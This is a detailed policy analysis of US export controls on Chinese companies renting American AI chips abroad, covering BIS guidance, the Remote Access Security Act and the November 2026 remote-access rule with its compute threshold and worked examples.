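A percentage limit makes little sense as a security measure. A data centre with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese developer and still comply, while a small host with two Chinese start-ups and one Malaysian bank as customers might not. The limit would make hosts less dependent on Chinese customers, but it wouldn't stop any of those customers from training a large model.

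According to the same report, Nvidia had started asking who the end users of its chips were. Nvidia can insist on an answer because hosts badly want its next generation of chips, but it also earns money from every sale it approves.

In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

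BIS released its rule on remote access within days of the resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. BIS had been studying the rentals since at least August, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published in December, Rhodium Group considers whether the United States will bargain with China over its controls or enforce them robustly, and expects something in between.

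### The argument for letting Chinese companies rent

Tan sets out an argument for leaving the gap open. A Chinese developer that rents American chips has less need for Chinese ones, and the United States can cut it off later if its work becomes more threatening. Tan adds that Washington can use this threat only once. After a cut-off, the United States would have nothing left to withhold, and China would have a strong reason to develop its own chip industry faster.

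China might also retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need for magnets. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. Hosts in Southeast Asia might turn to Chinese hardware if American chips came with too many conditions, though Chinese makers currently have few AI chips to spare.

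Supporters of restrictions reply that renting weakens American leverage, because a Chinese company that can rent the best chips has less reason to want the slightly weaker ones Washington offers to sell, and Beijing has less reason to make concessions to get them. These supporters also point out that Chinese developers are using rented chips to catch up with the American companies whose technology they supposedly depend on.

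The ability to cut off rented chips gives leverage over customers, but that leverage shrinks as they finish training their models, and the prospect of a cut-off encourages them to reserve capacity early. In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese AI companies were rushing to do this before Washington tightened its rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that Moonshot reportedly looked as far as Europe, mostly for chips to run its models.

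Renting might also let American intelligence agencies monitor Chinese developers. Tan raised this possibility in May 2026, a month before Section 702 expired. The argument was weak even then, because it is strongest for American hosts, and Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly choose data centres in other countries because the American government can see less there.

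## Guidance, licence conditions and a bill on remote access, May 2025 to autumn 2026

BIS could restrict some of these leases without treating cloud computing as an export. Its rules already required a licence for a chip if the seller knew it would help a weapons programme or a foreign military's intelligence service, and a chip can do that whether it is rented or bought. In May 2025 BIS explained how these rules applied to AI training. In January 2026 it offered to license some chips for China, with conditions on who could log in to them. Congress considered a bill that would give BIS power over remote access itself.

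### When a host's knowledge creates a licence duty

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) published a policy statement updating its earlier advisory opinions. It listed activities that may need a licence:

- sending advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud company, who will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in Macau, China or another D:5 country
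- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud company already has, so that they train models for such companies
- any support or service by an American that may assist such training.

The person needs a licence only if they also know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. For example, a Malaysian host needs no licence to rent H100s to the robotics firm in Shenzhen, which uses them to train a model to steer warehouse robots. But if the firm then asks the host's engineers to help load satellite images for the Chinese army's reconnaissance branch, the host knows enough to need a licence before it continues.

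Most hosts would never get such a request. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding inconvenient facts, but a host that never looks inside any customer's machines can plausibly deny doing so.

BIS also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies, if those models could support weapons or military intelligence. A company could be listed without breaking any rule. *Rescind and Replace* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that this could punish companies that lacked the required knowledge, or whose work had no other connection to the EAR. For a foreign host, the threat probably matters more than the licence duty, because a listing would cut off its supply of new American chips. The threat also gives the host little idea of which customers are safe to serve. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes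 that the guidance documents are not official rules.

### Red flags for chip sellers

A companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 red flags for companies that sell chips, most of them about smuggling. Examples include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, wants a large order delivered to a home, or gives a law office as the place of use. Another is a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.

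Two of the red flags apply to hosts with real data centres: a customer that won't reveal where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and a cloud company that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also suggested that sellers ask each cloud customer to state in writing that it doesn't provide advanced chips for training models on behalf of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

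That statement goes well beyond the licence duty because it makes no exception for civilian models. Tencent got access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The lease was lawful, but if Tencent meant to train models, Datasection could hardly have signed the statement honestly. A red flag obliges a seller to ask questions but doesn't forbid the sale, and the seller earns money only if it finds the answers good enough.

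BIS recommended extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts for advanced chips, enough for about 7,000 H100s if the building draws twice as much power as the chips. It also recommended visiting the site or sending an independent auditor, and asked sellers to take particular care outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of American allies. The largest lease that journalists have documented was in Japan, which is in that group and where BIS had therefore asked for less caution.

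### H200s for China

Until January 2026, anyone applying to send an Nvidia H200 to China could expect a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security then began reviewing applications case by case for chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read stored data, and it matters especially for inference because the chip has to keep rereading the model's weights as it generates an answer.

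According to the manufacturers' specifications, the H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is far over the limit.

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The seller must show that its Chinese orders won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed to fill them. For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau can't exceed half the total sold for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, customers in China and Macau could buy up to 500,000.

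An independent laboratory must also confirm that each shipment performs as described, though it may test only a sample. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale. H200s are made in Taiwan, so they have to travel to the United States before going to China. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences to ship them to China from a third country.

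The remaining conditions concern what happens after delivery. The seller must describe to BIS the buyer's physical security and its KYC procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users, including military and intelligence bodies, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List. The seller must also list any remote customers the buyer intends to serve that are located in, or have an ultimate parent based in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

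BIS called for "rigorous" KYC but did not specify which documents the buyer must collect, although its January 2024 draft for American clouds had done so. Nor did it set a standard for physical security like the Diffusion Rule's 15-minute response to an alarm. It expected about 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems too low for a large cloud company that has to attach its customer list.

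### A Chinese cloud company as an American gatekeeper

Suppose Alibaba buys H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou and rents them to other Chinese companies. It would in effect have to enforce American export controls, by turning away the Chinese military and any Chinese customer on the Entity List. It would also have to give its American supplier a list of its other remote customers for the US government.

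BIS had few alternatives, because Nvidia can't see who logs in to a chip after selling it. But Alibaba would have strong reasons not to do the job well. It answers to the Chinese government, and a 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from helping to carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against Chinese organisations. Giving BIS the customer list might also need official approval under China's Data Security Law, if Chinese officials regard BIS as a law enforcement agency.

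BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. But American inspectors can't enter a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent, so the seller and BIS depend heavily on the buyer's word. The list of customers will also go out of date quickly, because it shows who, at the time the seller applies, the buyer intends to serve, and cloud companies gain customers all the time.

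The rule partly deals with this by restricting the models. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise that neither it nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed on the licence without BIS's agreement. They also can't give a barred party remote access to a model trained on the chips. Read literally, these conditions would stop them from publishing such a model for free download, as Alibaba and other Chinese developers often do. Enforcing this would be remarkable, and once a model is public, nobody can keep the Chinese army from using it.

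The rule also treats exports to China more favourably than exports of the same chip to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. Alibaba could get case-by-case review for H200s in Hangzhou, but BIS would still presumptively deny a licence for H200s at an Alibaba site in Malaysia, where inspections would probably be easier. Yet in January 2026 Alibaba could rent H200s from a Malaysian host without a licence, as long as the work had no prohibited purpose.

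### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, the day before BIS filed the H200 rule for publication, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. All 22 votes against came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025.

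The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a House bill printed in the Congressional Record, would add remote access to that list and to the act's sections on licences and penalties. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

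A companion bill, S. 3519, had been before the Senate since December 2025. Its sponsors were Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. Its definition, in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower.

| | House, H.R. 2683 | Senate, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
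| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including foreign subsidiaries |
| Type of service | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | The same, but only outside the United States |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
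| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Commerce Control List sets out the items that BIS controls individually, including advanced chips. Export jurisdiction is far wider and includes ordinary office software. The Senate bill's examples of serious risk include training a model that makes it much easier to build biological weapons, automates cyberattacks or evades human control through deception.

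The Senate's wording, "has demonstrated", could be hard to apply to a new model, because nobody can demonstrate what the model will do until somebody has trained it, and by then the customer may have downloaded it. BIS could answer that earlier models had already demonstrated the danger of that kind of training, but a company that was refused a licence might dispute this. The House's "could pose" avoids the problem by giving the Commerce Secretary more discretion.

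The House definition also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This wording is awkward because a customer can hardly log in to a server without knowing it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) interprets it as requiring at least negligence about the item being used remotely. On that reading, a host might be liable for overlooking obvious signs of who its customer was. The bill leaves the standard for criminal guilt unchanged.

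Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, misstated the bill's scope during the short House debate. He said it covered users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but that limit was in the Senate bill, not in the text the House was voting on.

### Chips only, or software and models too

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate bill covers too few services. The bill would apply to a restricted company that rents servers and installs its own training software, but not to one that trains the same model through platform as a service (PaaS), where the cloud company manages the tools. The think tank wants Congress to add PaaS, including managed services for training and running AI.

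This is a sensible correction. The chips and the finished model could be identical in both cases, and a restricted customer would only have to choose a different product from the same cloud company. The company would probably also know more about the customer's work on a managed platform than on a rented server.

Software as a service (SaaS) is a harder case, because the customer uses a finished program that the provider runs, such as online accounting, email or a chatbot. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* interprets the House bill as covering SaaS. BIS might therefore be able to require a licence before a foreigner could ask an American AI model a question, even if the model's weights never left the United States.

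The government had already tried something similar. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the controls for military intelligence and applied to sending the models out of the country. It left unclear whether using a model online counted as sending it, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS thinks Congress could use the bill to state what BIS may and may not do about access to models, so that officials wouldn't have to stretch powers written for something else.

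Congress also has to choose whether the bill covers only AI chips, the whole Commerce Control List or everything under export jurisdiction. The text of the 2024 bill used the control list. Lawler's April 2025 version covered everything, had no risk test and let Commerce add "any other form of access" by regulation. The House later removed that power and added a risk test.

IAPS prefers the control list, which would let BIS restrict online use of specialised chip-design software without restricting ordinary software. A chips-only law would not cover that design software, but it would be easier for hosts to follow and would cover the leases that prompted the bill. The case for going further depends on whether remote use of other controlled items is a serious problem, and the bill's supporters have said much less about that.

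### The arguments for and against the bill

Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill in the House debate, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and three co-signers cited Tencent's lease and a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions over human rights, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

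The letter argues that civilian customers matter because the Chinese military buys from them. It cites a Georgetown University study in which nearly three-quarters of the Chinese army's AI suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. That finding is a good reason to doubt that a host can tell military customers from commercial ones by name, but it doesn't show how many of those suppliers used rented American chips.

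Lawyers who advise cloud companies emphasise the disruption to business. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* warns that the bill could seriously disrupt compliance systems that companies based on nearly twenty years of guidance that cloud computing was not an export. Latham & Watkins advise cloud customers to plan for losing access while a licence application is pending. Losing access for even a few weeks could ruin a company that relies on rented chips to serve the public.

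The Senate bill takes some account of these worries. Commerce would have to tell Congress how any planned regulation might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies. Within a year, after holding a public meeting with industry, it would also have to recommend ways to protect privacy, cut compliance costs and speed up licensing.

Two members of the House proposed a milder measure in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That could be useful, because the Stored Communications Act generally bars hosts from volunteering customer records to the government. But a host that had already chosen to do business with a Chinese developer would have little reason to report it.

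### What a new law would add

Neither version of the Remote Access Security Act would itself forbid a lease. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying the items, the customers and how it would judge licence applications. Americans for Responsible Innovation presented this as a reason for senators to support the bill. The bill's effect would therefore also depend on BIS, which had just made it easier to sell H200s to China.

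BIS already claimed authority to require a licence for remote training on American chips where someone knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, and it could attach conditions to chip licences. Senator McCormick therefore overstated the case in saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on American chips remotely (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). In November 2026, without waiting for the bill, BIS created section 744.24, an end-use control on chips for data centres with large Chinese customers.

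These powers mostly depend on someone shipping a chip or changing its use in a foreign country. If Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Virginia and it stays there, nobody has exported it, and an in-country transfer can happen only abroad. A new law would therefore most clearly add power over data centres in the United States. Under such a law, BIS could require the Virginia host to get a licence before renting to the Shenzhen firm, even for a civilian model.

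The law would also strengthen BIS's legal position abroad. To regulate chips that a foreign host already owns, BIS has to argue that renting them to a new customer changes their end use or end user. The host can reply that it is still the user and that its business is still renting out chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's November 2026 claims about the legality of earlier leases "contestable". Under either bill, BIS could license the rental itself without making that argument, at least for the customers and services that the bill covered.

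The Senate bill was still waiting for a vote on 30 July 2026, when Freshfields said it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were already using the defence bill to pursue export controls. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to add three measures aimed at China to it. These appear to have been the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, reported that by mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Remote Access Security Act does not appear to have become law by early December. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again, as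 they did after the 2024 bill stalled.

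## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule that requires export licensing for large leases of American AI chips to Chinese companies, even for purely civilian work. It took effect three days later as an "interim final rule", meaning BIS put it into force before hearing public comments. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

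New section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence for chips that will serve large Chinese customers from data centres in other countries. A separate requirement covers most shipments of advanced chips to five countries, whoever the customers are. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule and gives chip factories fewer ways to ship advanced chips for designers in certain countries. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence because an executive order changed the official term.

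### What section 744.24 requires

An exporter such as Nvidia needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will give a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this a "logical extension" of its existing controls. Exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send such chips to a Chinese company's own site outside China (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026), but the company could still rent the same chips in a nearby data centre owned by another firm.

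The section covers the advanced chips that BIS lists under the code 3A090, including the H100 and its successors, and the servers built around those chips. Morrison Foerster say it also covers related software and technology, and products that BIS lists elsewhere because they contain encryption. The section does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, when a company sells it separately.

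The rule still covers a chip after it is built into a foreign-made server. The EAR usually don't apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, often up to 25 per cent, but BIS allows no such exemption here. A Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia chips therefore needs a licence to send those servers to a data centre that it knows will serve a large Chinese customer.

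The usual "knowledge" test applies at the time of each transaction. Nvidia needs no licence under this section to ship chips to a Japanese host that has no Chinese customers and no plans for any, even if Tencent rents the whole site a year later. The host would need a licence at that point. But Nvidia can't protect itself by not asking questions, because BIS expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers.

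That due diligence is broader than the licence test because it includes any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China or the other listed countries. A Singapore company with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder isn't a restricted customer if its head office is in Singapore and it has no parent elsewhere, but its host still has to look into the shareholding. A European carmaker that belongs to a Chinese group is a restricted customer, even if all its engineers are in Europe. A Chinese start-up might try to avoid the test by moving its head office and holding company to Singapore, and the host would then have to judge whether the move was genuine.

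The rule also applies to access through resellers, because it covers indirect access and computing done "for" a restricted company. If a Singapore firm rents 2,000 H100s and resells the access to the robotics firm in Shenzhen, the chips still serve a Chinese customer. The same is probably true if the Singapore firm uses the chips itself to train the model on the robotics firm's behalf.

BIS reviews applications case by case when a Malaysian host wants H200s to rent to Alibaba, but it still presumes refusal when Alibaba wants them for its own site in Malaysia. The host therefore has a better chance of approval. This difference may be justified because BIS can make the host promise to cut Alibaba off.

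BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a person sees, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. ByteDance could therefore rent chips to rank TikTok videos without a licence under this section, but might need one to train a language model. A host would struggle to tell these uses apart, because it doesn't normally look at the data, and the classifiers that separate training from other work wouldn't distinguish training a recommender from training a language model. The host would have to rely largely on what ByteDance told it, and ByteDance could later use the same chips for something else.

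Hosts that already served large Chinese customers when BIS published the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Comments close less than a month before that deadline, so BIS has little time to revise the rule before hosts must comply. A host that applies in good time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to issue the licence.

### What 12 million TPP buys

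"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. Nvidia sells its newer GB200 chips in racks of 72, and its specifications give each chip a TPP of about 40,000. Four racks total roughly 11.5 million, so a Chinese customer could rent four without triggering the rule, but not five.

To find out what a cluster at the threshold could train, take the H100's dense 16-bit speed and assume 40 per cent utilisation:

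758 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that rate, the cluster would need the following times:

| Amount of computing | For comparison | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | More than AlphaFold 2 needed | About 4 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 per cent of a 10^26 training run | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 386 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in the revoked order of 2023 | 10.6 years |

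Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times, but such a cluster would still be a poor choice for training a leading model from scratch. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on the same assumptions would take about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold.

There are still reasons to set the threshold this low. Fine-tuning needs so little computing that 758 H100s could adapt a very large model within weeks. BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, which doesn't require a long training run. And a low threshold makes it harder for a customer to split its work among hosts. A company that stayed just under the threshold at each site would need 43 unconnected sites to assemble 32,500 H100s, and would have great trouble training one model across them.

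The drawback is that the rule covers many customers who are far from the frontier of AI development. A cluster of 758 H100s needs only about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS recommended extra scrutiny of data centres in 2025. Renting it at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $1.1 million a month, which a Chinese bank or carmaker could easily afford. The threshold will also cover smaller clusters as chips improve, unless BIS raises it. About 300 GB200 chips already match the rated performance of 758 H100s.

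The leases that prompted the rule are well above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia total about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan total about 540 million, or 45 times. Shenzhen University's Amazon account, on its own, was far too small for the rule to cover.

Small customers matter if BIS adds their computing power together instead of applying the threshold to each customer separately. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests a separate total for each customer. But Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering access for "companies", and the word "aggregate" also suggests that BIS may combine customers. Three Chinese tenants with 300 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but not separately. If BIS combines customers, a large cloud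 region in Singapore could exceed the threshold through hundreds of small Chinese customers, and the provider would have to identify all of them to find out. A cautious host would assume that customers are combined until BIS settles the matter.

BIS also counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. This prevents a host from putting 500 chips in each of two connected buildings and treating them as separate. But large clouds routinely connect their sites, so one provider's data centres in several countries might count as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest, and recommends commenting on how BIS calculates the total.

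### The licence for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies whatever the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, so BIS can examine a shipment before it leaves. This helps against smuggling because a buyer that plans to send chips on to China will lie about its customers. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

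Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can still receive chips in these countries without this licence if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exclusion applies only to the country licence, so an American cloud company with a large Chinese customer in Malaysia still has to deal with section 744.24. The two requirements combine like this when an exporter knows who the customers will be:

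| Chips for | Large Chinese customer | Licence under section 744.24 | Country licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud in Malaysia | No | No | No, if the exporter reports |
| American cloud in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | No, if the exporter reports |
| Malaysian cloud in Malaysia | No | No | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese cloud in Japan | Yes | Yes | No |

This gives American clouds an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence even if they serve only Malaysian hospitals. BIS has more power over American companies, which is a fair reason to trust them more. But American ownership doesn't guarantee that a host knows its customers, as Amazon's dealings with Chinese resellers showed.

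BIS says it will watch for foreign governments that tolerate evasion. It says they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a worse status under US export rules, and that it may add foreign companies involved to the Entity List. Ending the Diffusion Rule removed the licence requirement for most of the world, but older requirements remain for many countries, including the Gulf states.

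### Is a new tenant a transfer?

BIS requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer a chip for use in supplying computing power to restricted companies. It could instead have reversed its 2009 letter and declared that renting out a chip is an export.

This works well for new shipments. Sending Nvidia chips from Texas to Malaysia is clearly an export, and BIS has long required licences for goods that will serve a forbidden purpose. The law applies in the same way whether that purpose is a missile programme or a cloud service.

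The argument is harder to make when the chips are already in Malaysia and the host rents them to a new Chinese customer, because the chips don't move and their owner stays the same. BIS says that the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the "transfer" must get a licence. This is right only if the new lease counts as an in-country transfer because it changes the chips' end use or end user.

BIS has a good argument about end use. The 2018 act's definition of a transfer doesn't require anyone to hand over the item. If a factory owner switches a machine tool from making car parts to making missile parts, its end use changes even if the machine never moves. By the same reasoning, the end use of chips changes when they go from running a chatbot for a Malaysian bank's customers to training a model for a Chinese developer.

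The host can reply that only the customer has changed, so BIS is really describing a new end user. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, but the tenant hasn't received a chip. BIS itself treated the customer as receiving a service in the 2009 letter.

The host could also cite the Remote Access Security Act. When Representative Mike Lawler introduced the bill, he told colleagues that physical export controls didn't apply to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If BIS already had the power to regulate remote access, the bill would be partly unnecessary. This helps the host only a little, because what one representative said in 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

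BIS probably has the better case when a tenant takes over a fixed block of chips for several years, because those chips then have an identifiable new use. Its case is weaker for a shared pool in which software assigns jobs to whatever chip is free. The total for Chinese customers might exceed 12 million TPP at noon and fall below it by evening, and it would be strange to treat such a brief rise as a transfer of chips by the host.

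Services that began before the rule are even harder to fit into the definition, because neither the use nor the user changed on 19 November. This may explain why BIS warns the hosts of these services that they will "face future export restrictions" if they don't get a licence in time. BIS can refuse to license a host's next order of chips without proving that the existing lease was a transfer. If BIS acted on the rule's contestable claims about earlier leases, hosts could face penalties for contracts they signed relying on the 2009 letter.

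The dispute may never reach a judge. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most ordinary procedures for challenging a regulation, so a host might have to wait until BIS tried to penalise it before it could challenge the rule in court. Few hosts that want more Nvidia chips would risk a penalty.

### Chips that stay in the United States

BIS refers in one place to data centres "wherever located" and in another to "overseas data centers". The difference matters to a Chinese company that wants to rent chips in Virginia. "Wherever located" seems to include Virginia, but the rule still requires a licence only when there is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

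Renting out a chip that stays in Virginia is none of these. Section 744.24 is therefore best read as not applying to chips that stay in the United States, however many a Chinese customer rents. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS extend its controls to these rentals.

Chips in the United States might still count toward the total. If a provider links its Virginia site to one in Malaysia, BIS could count a Chinese customer's chips at both sites. The provider might then need a licence to send new chips to Malaysia, though not for the lease in Virginia.

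A rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips therefore leaves the United States as one of the few places where they can lawfully rent large numbers of them without a licence. Many may not want to, because the US government can see more of what happens in its own country, and a Chinese developer that moved there would have to expect Congress or BIS to close the gap. American hosts also remain bound by sanctions and by the older rules on weapons and military intelligence.

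### A Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia

A hypothetical Malaysian company runs 4,000 H100s in Johor, near Singapore. In early 2026 it rented 1,200 of them for five years to a company registered in Kuala Lumpur, which uses them to train warehouse robots. The tenant belongs to a robotics firm in Shenzhen. None of the operator's other customers is Chinese.

The operator first has to find out who owns the tenant. The invoices name a Malaysian company, but the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, so the tenant counts as Chinese. The 1,200 chips total about 19 million TPP, well over the threshold. Training robots doesn't qualify for the recommender system exemption, even if the work is harmless. The operator must therefore decide what to do before 17 February.

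The operator could apply for a licence. The civilian purpose should help, and the operator could offer to report the tenant's use of the chips or let BIS inspect the site. But it can't be sure of getting an answer in time, and the tenant may not want to describe its work to the US government.

The operator could cut the lease by 443 chips, to 757. The tenant's training would take over 50% longer, but neither company would need a licence for the lease. If the operator later rented even one H100 to another Chinese customer, however, the total could exceed the threshold on the stricter reading.

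Splitting the chips between Johor and a second site would avoid that loss only if BIS regarded the sites as separate. The tenant would want to connect them to train a single model, which could make them linked data centres. The operator would also need to be able to give a reason for the move other than avoiding the rule.

Ending the lease would satisfy BIS but might breach the contract, which has more than four years left. A Malaysian court might not accept an American regulation as an excuse, just as the Delhi High Court didn't accept EU sanctions as a reason for SAP to stop serving Nayara. If the operator has business in China, the tenant's parent might also try to use the Chinese law that prohibits helping to enforce foreign sanctions. The operator would be much better off if its contract let it suspend service whenever export rules required.

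Finally, the operator could keep the lease and ignore the rule. BIS can't remotely switch off the chips it already has. This might make sense for a company that never expected to buy American chips again. But the operator would risk losing access to new chips and to American suppliers generally, while a competitor that complied could keep expanding.

Whether the operator keeps the lease probably depends on its plans for growth. Malaysia is one of the five countries, so the operator needs a licence for any new advanced chips even if it drops the tenant. BIS is likely to ask about existing customers when it reviews the application. If the operator wants 10,000 new chips and the tenant leases 1,200 old ones, the operator has a strong reason to reduce or end the lease, even if it has a good legal argument that the lease was never a transfer.

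### Responses in Washington and the industry

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That overstates the policy. In January BIS had begun considering H200 sales to China, and the new rule lets Chinese companies rent chips better than the H200 if BIS grants the host a licence.

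AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that former Commerce official Kate Koren said the rule would affect China much more than adding one company to the Entity List would. This is plausible because a listing affects only the named company and its affiliates, while the rule applies to every host with a large Chinese customer. The effect depends heavily on how readily BIS grants licences. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

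Nvidia, which had strongly opposed the Diffusion Rule, declined to comment on the new one. Industry lawyers quickly told clients to review their customers and contracts, and Morrison Foerster suggested they also consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations. Hosts have most to gain from asking BIS to define the total more clearly. BIS could easily say whether it counts customers separately, and a clear answer could spare large cloud providers from tracing the ownership of thousands of small accounts.

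The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan's publication, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Commerce and the Treasury were then openly disagreeing over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but Commerce had not. Trump described one side as wanting to be friendly with China and the other as wanting a "blowup", and called both views acceptable. The dispute makes the rule's effect harder to predict, because BIS has to decide applications case by case and had just told the public that other departments wrote the rule.

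### China's response

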